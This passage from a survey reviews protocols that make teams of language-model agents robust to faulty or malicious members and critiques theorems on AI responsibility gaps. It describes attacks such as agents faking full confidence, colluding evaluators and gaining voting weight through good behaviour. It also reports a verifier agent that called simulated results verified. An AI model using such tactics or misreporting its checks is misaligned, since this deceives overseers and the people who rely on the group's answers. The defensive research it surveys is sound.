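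Agents also have to act on the evidence they have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the eventual error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on regardless, as when a verifier noted that some distances were only simulated but still reported the result as verified. In 31% of the failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully corrected the underlying error. Typically, the team changed its next step but kept the false belief behind the problem.

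These figures do not measure how often teams ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. Most runs in which an agent noticed and repaired a mistake would have succeeded, so the sample would exclude them. A language model annotated the runs, and in 59% of those that also had human labels, it placed the start of the error within one step of the human label.

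## Tests of protocols built to withstand malicious language-model agents

Protocols for language-model agents usually have to do more than classical ones. Castro and Liskov's replicas only have to agree on which requests to carry out and in what order, but a team that answers questions should also pick a good answer. Since 2025, researchers have built several protocols meant to do both and tested them with faulty members. Most of these tests measure accuracy on questions with known answers, but high accuracy doesn't show that a group would agree under every possible attack.

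### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, let confidence decide. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and gets a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour has a higher score.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average score. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

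The simpler version gets the scores by asking each agent in the prompt how confident it is. The other uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. The classifiers were correct about 84% to 85% of the time in mathematics and 93% to 95% of the time on questions about whether a request is safe to answer.

The main tests used groups of seven, six of them labelled Byzantine. When all seven could exchange messages directly, the results were as follows.

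| Task (ten questions each) | Source of confidence | Agents right at the start | Group's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | agent's own statement | 70% | 90% |
| School mathematics | internal activity | 14% | 100% |
| Safety of requests | agent's own statement | 26% | 30% |
| Safety of requests | internal activity | 14% | 100% |
| Common sense | agent's own statement | 41% | 50% |
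| Common sense | internal activity | 14% | 100% |

Zheng and colleagues report tolerating a fault rate of 85.7%, or six faulty agents out of seven. The six ran a weaker model than the seventh, for example GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o mini, but they followed every step, reported their scores honestly and told everyone the same thing. In the terms used earlier, they had epistemic faults.

The weak agents also gave many correct answers. In the mathematics tests with stated confidence, 59% to 70% of agents started with the correct answer, so the six weak agents must have been right more than half the time even if the strong agent was never wrong. The tests based on internal activity were harder because only the strong agent started with the right answer. But the researchers had picked questions on which the two models differed, which made it easier to show the classifier's value.

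### Why this does not contradict the one-third limit

The one-third limit covers the worst case, and six honest but weak models are far from that case, so a good result against them does not contradict the theorem.

The task also differs from the Byzantine generals problem, in which each general's preference is private and the generals can check a report of it only by asking others. An agent can check a mathematics answer by working through the problem, so one capable agent may be able to correct six others.

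Agreement is also trivial when six out of seven agents are faulty, because only non-faulty agents have to agree and there is only one. But a protocol that tolerates up to six faults must also work when three agents are faulty and the other four have to agree. The theorem shows that this is impossible with unsigned messages.

The accuracy figures can be high even when the agents disagree. In the internal-activity tests on a star network with a weak agent at the centre, the group's answer was right every time, but only 29% of the agents held it at the end. The group's answer came from the third step, in which someone trustworthy has to collect all the answers and scores.

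### Faking confidence

A malicious agent can attack the protocol by claiming to be certain. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this attack. Their evidence that confidence is a useful signal comes from models that were trying to answer correctly. The classifier makes lying harder if the operator runs all the models and calculates the scores itself, but if an agent runs on someone else's computer, its owner can report any score.

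*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the version with stated confidence against agents that always claimed a score of 1.0, and compared it with the paper's own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus. The table shows how often the strong agents were right when all seven agents in a group were connected. Each group had four strong agents, two weak agents and one liar, except in the last row, where it had four strong agents and three liars.

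| Questions | Strong model | Before discussion | After confidence weighting | After Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The collapse follows from the second step of the confidence protocol, because a score of 1.0 outranks every honest score below it and, in a fully connected group, reaches every agent at once. Lee and colleagues did not test the classifier version, so their result does not show how well that version would work where the operator controls the models.

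### One round of Self-Anchored Consensus

In Self-Anchored Consensus, agents ignore each other's self-reported reliability. Each agent uses its own model to score its own answer and every answer it receives. The designer sets F, the maximum number of faulty neighbours that any reliable agent may have. Each agent discards the F lowest-scoring answers among those that score below its own, or all of those if there are fewer than F. It then shows its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks it to keep or revise the agent's answer.

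Suppose seven agents are all connected, F is 3, and the correct answer is 42. Agent 1 also has the answer 42 and gives itself a score of 0.80. It might score the others like this:

| Agent | Answer | Agent 1's score | What agent 1 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 0.90 | keeps it |
| 3 | 42 | 0.85 | keeps it |
| 4 | 45 | 0.70 | keeps it |
| 5 | 36 | 0.60 | discards it |
| 6 | 40 | 0.30 | discards it |
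| 7 (a liar claiming certainty) | 17 | 0.10 | discards it |

Four answers score below 0.80, and agent 1 discards the lowest three. Its model then receives two answers that match its own and one that differs, so the agent will probably keep 42.

The same rule can lead an agent to discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. Suppose agent 4 gives its own answer, 45, a score of 0.95 and gives each of the three agents that answered 42 a score of 0.05. If it scores all the other agents above 0.05, it discards the three correct answers. Lee and colleagues identify such overconfidence as a key way the protocol can fail.

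They prove two things about the rule. First, every answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. If it keeps a faulty agent's answer that scored below its own, it must have discarded F answers that scored no higher. At most F of its neighbours are faulty, and one of those is the agent whose answer it kept, so at least one discarded answer came from a reliable agent and scored no higher than the kept one. This doesn't guarantee that the kept answers are correct, because a wrong answer can still score well.

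The second result requires a network in which, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that set. Lee and colleagues call such a network (F + 1)-robust. Seven fully connected agents meet the condition for F up to 3, while a chain of agents meets it only for F = 0. If the condition holds, each agent can ignore F neighbours and at least one agent's information can still reach all the others. The proof does not show that this agent is honest, and neither result guarantees that the honest agents reach the same answer.

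In most of the tests, Self-Anchored Consensus was better at limiting damage than at improving strong agents. Some groups of small models did improve. On MATH-500, weak agents rose from 42% to 55% and strong agents from 68% to 72%. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, strong agents rose from 51% to 64%. On HMMT, four of the seven agents answered every question correctly before exchanging any messages, so a majority vote would have scored 100%. The honest majority scored 93% after six rounds of the protocol. Those rounds take 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for the vote.

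The attack was also easy to resist because the malicious agents sent stored answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions. They never tried to write a convincing wrong answer or to influence the model that scored it.

### A separate panel of judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a protocol in which several worker agents answer a question without communicating. A separate group of evaluator agents then scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores, combine them by a fixed rule, and choose the answer with the highest combined score.

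The fault model is close to the classical one. Faulty agents may stay silent, equivocate, collude or give dishonest scores. The protocol requires signed messages, a synchronous network and an honest majority in each group. An existing broadcast protocol ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same scores, and they choose the same answer because they apply the same rule. The quality of that answer still depends on the evaluators' judgement.

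The group has no leader whose failure could delay it. In tests, the evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many of them were faulty. In the two leader-based protocols used for comparison, the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of faulty agents, but the test assumed the worst case, in which faulty leaders take their turns one after another.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority. Jo and Park based the two voting scores on an assumption that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass, rather than running the methods in full. With nine workers, that would be the fourth or fifth best answer, so an average leader would do better. The evaluators ran much stronger models than most of the workers, and the test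 did not measure how well an evaluator would answer the questions on its own.

The protocol combines scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of scores. In one example, Jo and Park started with ten workers, one of them malicious, and eight honest evaluators, then added faulty evaluators that gave the malicious answer full marks and every other answer zero. The group chose a correct answer with up to six faulty evaluators but chose the malicious answer with seven, even though seven out of 15 is still a minority.

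The likely reason is that the faulty evaluators gave identical scores. The geometric median is the point where the pulls of all the scores balance, and each score pulls with a strength of one. Seven identical scores keep the median at their shared position unless the combined pull of the other scores exceeds seven. When eight honest evaluators disagree across five criteria, their scores pull in slightly different directions, so their combined pull is less than eight and may be less than seven.

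The ordinary median of the total scores would have avoided this failure. All eight honest evaluators gave the best correct answer at least 66 out of 100 and the malicious answer at most 39. With seven faulty evaluators, the median would have been 66 for the correct answer and 39 for the malicious answer.

The malicious answer was also easy to recognise, because the researchers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers in it. Honest mistakes were harder to detect. With one faulty evaluator, a wrong answer from an honest worker scored 83.0, close to the winning 88.2 and far above the 55.6 given to one correct answer.

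### Unequal votes

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that keeps a leader but gives some agents' votes more weight than others'. The agent that receives a user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the rest. Each of them writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless its own is better. The leader's answer passes if its supporters hold more than two thirds of the total voting weight, and it becomes final after a second vote with the same threshold.

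An agent's voting weight is α times its share of the group's quality ratings plus β times its share of the trust ratings, where α + β = 1. If α and β are both 0.5, an agent with 12% of the quality ratings and 8% of the trust ratings has 10% of the voting weight.

The proof of safety assumes 3f + 1 agents and in effect counts their votes equally. With unequal votes, the faulty agents must hold less than a third of the total weight. If three out of ten agents are faulty and each has 15% of the votes, they hold 45% and can help two conflicting answers to pass. If four of the ten are faulty but have only 5% each, they hold 20%, so the group could withstand more than a third of its members being faulty. Weighting therefore helps only if the weights reflect which agents are trustworthy. An attacker could behave well until it had earned a large weight. In this protocol the leader also sets the other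 agents' weights, so a dishonest leader could favour its accomplices.

The tests provide little evidence on this point. Luo and colleagues drew the trust values from assumed distributions and left measuring trust to other research. They also defined "consensus security" as the probability that the leader's answer passes, so a harmful answer that passes counts as a success.

In a separate test with real models, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi proposed responses to 20 traffic accidents, and 15 volunteers rated the responses. Those chosen by voting averaged about 92 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. This suggests that voting can select better answers, but the test included no malicious agent.

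### When a group can stop discussing

Agents that read one another's reasoning often change their minds, so a majority in one round may disappear in the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* presents a protocol, Aegean, with a rule for when to stop. A leader collects answers from a majority of the agents and sends them to all the agents, which then revise their own. The discussion ends when at least α agents have given the same answer for β rounds in a row. Here α and β are unrelated to the voting weights above.

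Suppose three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and both α and β are 2. The majority for 17 has lasted only one round, so the discussion continues. In the next round, the first agent notices a mistake and changes its answer to 13, making the answers 13, 17 and 13. If at least two agents still answer 13 in the third round, the group stops and returns 13.

The protocol formally guarantees that the group eventually produces an answer, that any answer is at least as good as the best initial answer from some majority of the agents, and that later answers are never worse than earlier ones. Unlike ordinary consensus, it does not guarantee agreement in the usual sense, because it may produce several different answers. It assumes partial synchrony and tolerates only crashes.

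The guarantees about quality depend on the strong assumption that an agent that reads a set of answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The paper tests this by showing the small model Llama 3.1 8B the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The small model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics test rose from 3% to 54.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 had scored 70% alone, so the small model must sometimes have read a correct answer and still got the question wrong. If the assumption always held, every agent would match the best answer after one exchange, and the stopping rule would hardly matter.

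The proof that the group eventually answers also covers only the basic protocol, which can produce an answer after two rounds of revision. Agents that keep changing their answers might never satisfy the stopping rule, so the experiments set a limit of five rounds.

The measured savings are substantial. The comparison system waited for every agent in each round and ran up to a fixed number of rounds.

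| Test, using commercial models | Time with Aegean | Time with fixed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.0 seconds | 49.2 seconds |
| MMLU | 13.8 seconds | 57.2 seconds |
| AIME | 26.4 seconds | 72.5 seconds |
| IMO | 198.8 seconds | 543.6 seconds |

Much of the gain comes from not waiting for the slowest agent. In one AIME measurement, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Aegean also used 1.1 to 4.4 times fewer tokens than the comparison system, and its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that system's.

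Accuracy on GSM8K depended on β, the number of rounds of agreement required before stopping. Requiring one round gave 85% accuracy, and requiring two gave about 98%. Requiring three or four took longer without improving accuracy.

None of these tests included a liar. With three agents and α = 2, a liar needs only one mistaken agent to support the same wrong answer for two rounds. He and Yu's first quorum condition addresses this danger, which arises here because a quorum of two is no larger than one liar plus one mistaken agent.

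### Guarantees about messages and about small changes

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prove that a team of agents will not deadlock, without assuming anything about how good the agents' answers are. A message sequence chart is a diagram of which participant sends what to whom, and in what order. In their system, ZipperGen, a developer writes one chart for the whole team, and the software turns it into a separate program for each agent.

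Agents may not know which part of the plan the others are following. For example, if a planner decides whether a human should review its plan before a coordinator combines the results, the coordinator needs to know whether to wait for a review. ZipperGen assigns each such decision to one agent and automatically adds messages informing the other agents involved of the decision.

Bollig and colleagues proved that any partly completed run of the resulting programs can still be completed, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The result holds whatever the language models write, because the proof treats each call to a model as a step with an unknown output. The proof assumes that the calls return, that messages arrive in order and that every agent runs its assigned program. An agent that crashes can leave the others waiting, and a malicious one can ignore its program. The proof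 does not cover deadlocks inside a step, such as when two agents each hold a file that the other needs.

A plan that is free from deadlock can still produce a wrong result. In one test, models had to write plans for dividing an arithmetic calculation among three agents. All ten of GPT-4.1's plans passed the automatic checks and ran to the end, but only six gave the right number. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero and returned −10 instead of 0.

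Randomised smoothing can give a different kind of guarantee, that small changes to the input will not alter the decision. The method adds random noise to the input many times, makes a decision each time, and returns the most common one. The guarantee holds if that decision wins by a large enough margin. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply the method to groups of agents in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, with aerospace as an intended use.

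In the standard version for numerical inputs, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common decision has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

Suppose agents report the distance to another aircraft, the noise has a standard deviation of 20 metres, and all 100 noisy runs lead to the decision to turn. The operator can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which makes Φ⁻¹(p) at least about 1.5. The operator can be equally confident that changing one agent's report by less than 30 metres cannot reverse the decision.

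The guarantee covers only small changes, and it is probabilistic because the operator estimates p from a sample. A Byzantine agent might report a distance that is wrong by several kilometres, far outside the 30 metres. A stable decision can also be wrong. If every agent misunderstands which way to turn, adding noise to the distances will not reveal the mistake.

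## A theorem that responsibility cannot always be assigned

When agents that all followed their protocol have approved a harmful change, signatures cannot identify a culprit, and the victims have to look for someone who is morally or legally responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person always exists. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that it is wrong to hold the maker or operator of a learning machine responsible if they cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

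Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects this. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, either a human is responsible for what the machine did, or nobody is a fitting target for blame and the demand to blame someone has no basis. There is no responsibility gap in either case. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist, but argues that nobody has said clearly when they arise and that they are little cause for concern, since they never excuse carelessness or malice. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody is a contradiction in terms.

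*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents an "Accountability Incompleteness Theorem", which states that in some groups of humans and AI agents, no way of dividing responsibility can meet four reasonable conditions. The paper cites the impossibility theorem of Fischer and colleagues and the CAP theorem as models of what such a result can do for a field. The three results are similar only in that each states that several desirable conditions cannot all hold together. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof does not involve crashes, late messages or agreement, and neither of the older theorems implies it. Their theorem also depends on a moral question, whether a division of blame is legitimate, while the older theorems concern matters of fact, such as whether two agents reached the same decision.

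### Autonomy and feedback

The theorem concerns humans and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. Suppose one AI agent proposes trades, another decides their size, and a human trader reviews the results and adjusts the first agent's limits. These three form a feedback cycle. The theorem applies only if at least one cycle contains both a human and an AI agent, so it does not apply to the four agents looking after the server if they exchange messages only with one another.

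Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy on four scales from 0 to 1, but only two of them affect the result:

- Executive autonomy, x, is the probability that the agent does something outside the range of actions its human supervisor would approve.
- Epistemic autonomy, e, is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that would remain for someone who knew the supervisor's beliefs.

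An agent's compound autonomy is the product xe. For example, an agent with x = 0.8 and e = 0.75 has a compound autonomy of 0.6. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a cycle that includes a human.

The reason for multiplying the two numbers lies in a simple model of how an agent acts. With probability 1 − x it does what a human-aligned policy prescribes, which others can predict. With probability x it follows a policy of its own, and others can predict only a fraction 1 − e of that. The chance of predicting the agent is then at most

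(1 − x) + x(1 − e) = 1 − xe,

which is 0.4 in the example. Since every member of a cycle depends on what the others do, Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can foresee what the cycle will produce with a probability above 1 − Λ.

### The four conditions and the proof

Each agent gets a share of the responsibility for an outcome, and the shares have to meet four conditions, which the paper calls axioms:

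1. **Attributability.** An agent has a share only if its action affected how likely the outcome was.
2. **Foreseeability.** An agent's share is no larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one agent has a share of at least τ, a minimum fixed in advance.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

Now take a cycle with c members and an outcome that only those members can affect. By attributability, nobody else has a share. By foreseeability and the limit on prediction, no member's share is larger than 1 − Λ, so all the shares together come to at most c(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to come to 1. This is impossible if c(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the same as

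Λ > 1 − 1/c.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a cycle of two, about 0.667 for a cycle of three and 0.9 for a cycle of ten, so the smallest cycle in a group determines the group's threshold. The first, second and fourth conditions alone produce the contradiction.

One of the paper's examples is an invented trading firm with ten human traders and compliance officers and eight AI agents, in which the smallest mixed cycle has three members. Another is an invented hospital, where a diagnostic model, a treatment model and a physician form such a cycle.

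| Three-member cycle | Λ | Most that each member can foresee | Total | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 | none |
| Trading firm | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | none |
| Trading firm, more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 10% |
| Trading firm, far more autonomous agents | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.399 | 60% |

With Λ at 0.700, the firm must make one of three sacrifices. It can leave a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. It can assign that tenth anyway, say to a named compliance officer, although the officer did not foresee the outcome and may have had no part in it. Or it can reduce the agents' autonomy until Λ is back below 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest redesigning the loop, for instance by stopping the agents from adapting to their reviewers' reactions while a decision is under way. The theorem places no limit on autonomy if no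 cycle contains both humans and AI agents.

They argue that more auditing or transparency cannot remove the impossibility at a given level of autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count a tool that makes an agent's beliefs easier to predict as lowering its epistemic autonomy. They acknowledge that such a tool can bring a group back below the threshold, so a firm could solve its problem by buying one.

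The hospital example fits the paper's opening poorly. Tibebu and Shemtaga introduce the problem with an AI system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' protocol, and write that existing frameworks cannot satisfactorily determine who is accountable for the patient's death. But in their simplified version of the case, the group is far below the threshold. The calculation leaves out the agent that allocates resources, because that agent shares a loop only with another AI agent.

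### Whether autonomy limits foresight

The arithmetic in the last step of the proof is correct, but the theorem depends on the claim that nobody in the cycle can foresee an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, and that claim is false as stated.

Suppose an agent tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to buy or sell. Nobody can learn anything about its choice in advance, so both of its autonomy scores could be 1, and the formula would then give a zero chance of predicting the choice. But anyone can guess a coin toss correctly half the time. The model equates having no information about a choice with having no chance of predicting it correctly.

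The error is largest for outcomes that would be common even without the agents. If the market falls on 60% of days and the firm's agents change this only slightly, a trader who knows nothing about the agents can still foresee a fall with a probability of about 0.6. Three such members have a total of 1.8, which is more than enough to divide, but with Λ at 0.700 the paper's formula would limit each to 0.3.

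The slip occurs where the proof turns information into probability. It first limits how much an agent's knowledge can improve its forecast, then treats this as a limit on the forecast itself. The appendix contains a proof for the simpler case of two agents in which the missing term is still visible. There, foresight is at most

P(outcome) + √(I/2),

where I measures the information that the agent has about the outcome. The first term is how common the outcome is, and it has disappeared from the limit that the proof goes on to state.

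A short calculation shows that the claim itself is false, so a better proof would not help. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, a loss and no loss. If nobody outside the cycle can affect the probability of one, they can't affect the probability of the other, so the limit has to apply to both. With Λ at 0.700, each member could then give each outcome a probability of at most 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The theorem's conclusion also fails here. If each of three members foresees either outcome with a probability of 0.5, each can take a third of the responsibility, and all four conditions hold for any τ up to a third.

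Two other steps are doubtful. The first is the claim that every member of the cycle faces the same limit on foresight. An AI agent knows what it has just done, so its own autonomy doesn't stop it from foreseeing the result. In a cycle of one human and one AI agent, only the human's unpredictability could limit the AI agent's foresight, and the model doesn't measure that. The threshold of 0.5 for two-member cycles is therefore unsupported even if the rest of the argument is accepted.

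The other is the claim that every cycle produces some outcome that outsiders cannot affect. The appendix argues that an outsider's action doesn't change the rules that members of the cycle follow, but it can still change the information those rules respond to. The trading firm has 18 members and 77 mixed cycles, so the 15 people and agents outside the smallest cycle probably influence the three inside it. If so, some of those 15 could bear the missing tenth.

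### Rare accidents

The second half of the theorem states that below the threshold an acceptable division always exists. Tibebu and Shemtaga construct one by giving each agent a share in proportion to its foresight. If one agent could foresee the outcome with a probability of 0.8 and another with 0.4, they get two thirds and one third. Neither share exceeds the agent's foresight, only because the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If they were 0.2 and 0.1, the shares would be the same and would far exceed each agent's foresight.

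The proof therefore needs total foresight to be at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this from a legal test of causation, arguing that the contributions of all the causes must together account for the whole outcome. But three agents may fully cause a harm that each of them thought very unlikely. Suppose a treatment in the hospital example kills one patient in a hundred, and neither the physician nor the two models can predict which one. Each foresees the death with a probability of 0.01. Together, the three can bear only 3% of the responsibility, which leaves 97% unassigned even though the group is far below the threshold. The total of 2.475 in the table is an upper limit.

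The same result arises without AI. A driver whose trip has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone could bear at most 0.001% of the responsibility for a death. A corrected theorem could still prove an impossibility for outcomes that are rare and hard to predict, but most accidents with ordinary machines fit that description, so the agents' autonomy would no longer separate the cases where responsibility can be assigned from those where it cannot.

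### Treating a share of blame as a probability

The driver example also shows something odd about the foreseeability condition. Tibebu and Shemtaga base it on the principle that "ought implies can" and on legal writing about liability in proportion to the probability of having caused a harm. It is widely accepted that people should not be blamed for what they could not have foreseen, but it does not follow that someone who foresaw a 2% risk deserves at most 2% of the blame. Limiting blame to the foreseen probability is a moral choice that the mathematics cannot justify.

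Königs describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she cannot control or predict, without trying to identify or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. He holds her responsible because she was negligent, however likely the accident was. Under the foreseeability condition, her share of responsibility depends only on that likelihood, so it would be the same even if she had taken every precaution and the risk had not changed. Ignorance can also reduce an agent's share, since foresight depends on what the agent knew at the time. An operator who never reads the logs may lower the largest share that anyone can assign to him.

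Some philosophers doubt that foresight should have this central role. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the usual conditions of knowledge and control a "red herring" for AI, because evidence from cognitive science suggests that people's knowledge of and control over their own actions are limited in very similar ways. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm caused by AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. His main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that he had a duty to guard against. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users of a self-driving vehicle may all have to answer for an accident that none of them could foresee. This kind of responsibility is weaker than blame, and Kiener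 acknowledges that most philosophers do not yet recognise it.

Completeness is also open to question, because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity for people to split. If two people separately put a fatal dose of poison in the same glass, each seems fully responsible for the death, and neither becomes half as guilty because of the other. Compensation is different, since a victim who lost a million dollars should recover a million and no more. Completeness is thus more plausible for damages than for blame. But damages are where the law is readiest to drop the other conditions:

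- **Strict liability** obliges someone to pay because of what they did, whatever they knew or intended. It rejects the foreseeability condition.
- **Vicarious liability** makes one party answer for another, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. It can reject attributability too, if nothing the employer did made the harm more likely.
- **Joint and several liability** lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. If three traders are each liable for all of it, their liabilities add up to 300%, which violates completeness.

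Tibebu and Shemtaga mention Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) as a proposal for vicarious responsibility. They also cite joint and several liability in defence of completeness, as evidence that the law does not let part of a harm go unassigned. That is true, but only because the law lets a defendant's liability exceed what that defendant contributed. A firm above the threshold could likewise bear liability beyond its contribution, and the theorem gives no reason to consider that illegitimate unless one already accepts the foreseeability condition.

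### The simulated groups

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random groups of five humans and five AI agents. Some responsibility was left over in every group above the threshold and in none below it. They state that this checks only the model's internal consistency and is not evidence about real systems. It is a weak check even of consistency, because the program calculated the leftover responsibility from the theorem's own formula, 1 − c(1 − Λ), which guaranteed a sharp boundary at the threshold. The experiment also could not reveal the error in the limit on foresight, because no simulated agent tried to foresee anything.

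The paper's reported average shortfall of 19% is hard to reconcile with its set-up. When half of all possible links between ten members are present, almost every group contains a cycle of one human and one AI agent, so the threshold is 0.5, and almost every AI agent belongs to some mixed cycle. All five AI agents then need a compound autonomy above 0.5. With scores drawn evenly from 0 to 1, that should happen in about one group in 12,000, yet the paper reports the average for such groups from a sample of 1,000.

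Applying the theorem to a real group would require measuring autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from records of which actions humans approved, and epistemic autonomy by comparing the forecasts of agents and humans. They calculate that if each estimate is within δ of the truth, the compound figure is within 2δ. The trading firm is only 0.046 below its threshold, so both estimates would need to be accurate to about 0.023 to classify it with confidence.

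### Replies on weaker conditions and shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate the objection that completeness is too strict. If the shares need only add up to some fraction γ, the threshold rises to 1 − γ/c. For a cycle of three and γ = 0.8, it rises from 0.667 to 0.733, and the trading firm with Λ at 0.700 is acceptable again. They reply that this moves the boundary without removing it. They also consider full assignment the right standard, because an outside observer cannot tell whether a framework left responsibility unassigned deliberately or failed to assign it. This is a fair defence of completeness, but it does not address the foreseeability condition. In the example of the hospital patient, γ would have to fall to 0.03.

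Another possibility is to limit the group's total responsibility by what its members could foresee if they pooled their information. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility survives this change at a higher threshold. Their argument relies on an "interaction residual", which they describe as the fraction of an outcome's probability that the members' separate effects do not explain. For a simple cycle of three they give it as

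b / (1 − b),

where b is the product of the strengths of the three links. If each link has a strength of 0.9, b is 0.729 and the residual is about 2.7. No fraction of a probability can be larger than 1, so the formula cannot measure what they say it measures. In any case, the fact that effects do not add up neatly is no obstacle to foreseeing their combined result.

In their third reply, Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They associate this view with traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, in which responsibility is collective, and conclude that individualist frameworks are more restrictive than collective ones. They also propose assigning responsibility to coalitions, using tools such as the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result among those who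 produced it. The tenth left over at the trading firm would then belong jointly to the trader and the two agents. They leave the details to a companion paper. Those details matter because AI agents have no money of their own, so somebody would still have to decide which person or company pays the coalition's share.

### Who could have prevented the decision

A year earlier, Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, proved a theorem about responsibility without using shares or probabilities. They define an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the decision, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They illustrate this with the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles, under which the President must give the order and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles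 are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If the country is under attack and the President gives no order, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch on their own.

Naumov and Tao proved that every possible outcome has a responsible agent if and only if the procedure is an elected dictatorship, meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some moment one agent can secure either outcome by itself. That agent is responsible because it could have prevented the outcome that occurred. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. When some agents lack that knowledge, the procedures that always leave someone responsible form a class strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves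 that any procedure that never spreads responsibility over several agents must also be an elected dictatorship.

Unlike the Accountability Horizon, this result bears directly on fault-tolerant groups. Suppose the four agents looking after the server vote simultaneously, and a change needs three approvals. No agent can block a change alone, because the other three can approve it, and no agent can impose one alone. Naumov and Tao's definition requires such power for individual responsibility, so none of the four is individually responsible, whatever the group decides. The designer intends no agent to have this power, because a group that tolerates one Byzantine agent must not let any single agent impose or block a decision. If the agents instead vote one after another and can see the earlier votes, one of them can be responsible. When two have approved and one has rejected, the last to vote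 decides the outcome and is responsible for it.

Letting one person choose whether to hold the vote also closes the responsibility gap. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can settle a question herself or pass it to a committee that votes by secret ballot. No committee member is individually responsible, but the dean always is, because she could have chosen either outcome instead of delegating. The same holds for an operator who can rule on each request for write access or leave it to the four agents. If the agents approve a change that destroys data, she is responsible under this definition even if she had no way of foreseeing their mistake. Holding her responsible in that case violates Tibebu and Shemtaga's second condition.

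## Evidence on tracing harm to an agent, from simulations, logs and law

When a multi-agent system makes a harmful decision, someone usually has to find out which agent went wrong, if only to repair it. Researchers have tested how well this can be done, using simulations in which they chose the agent at fault and logs from teams of language models that failed. Legal writers and governments have begun to consider who should be held responsible for harm when agents from several companies worked together.

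### A simulation with planted culprits

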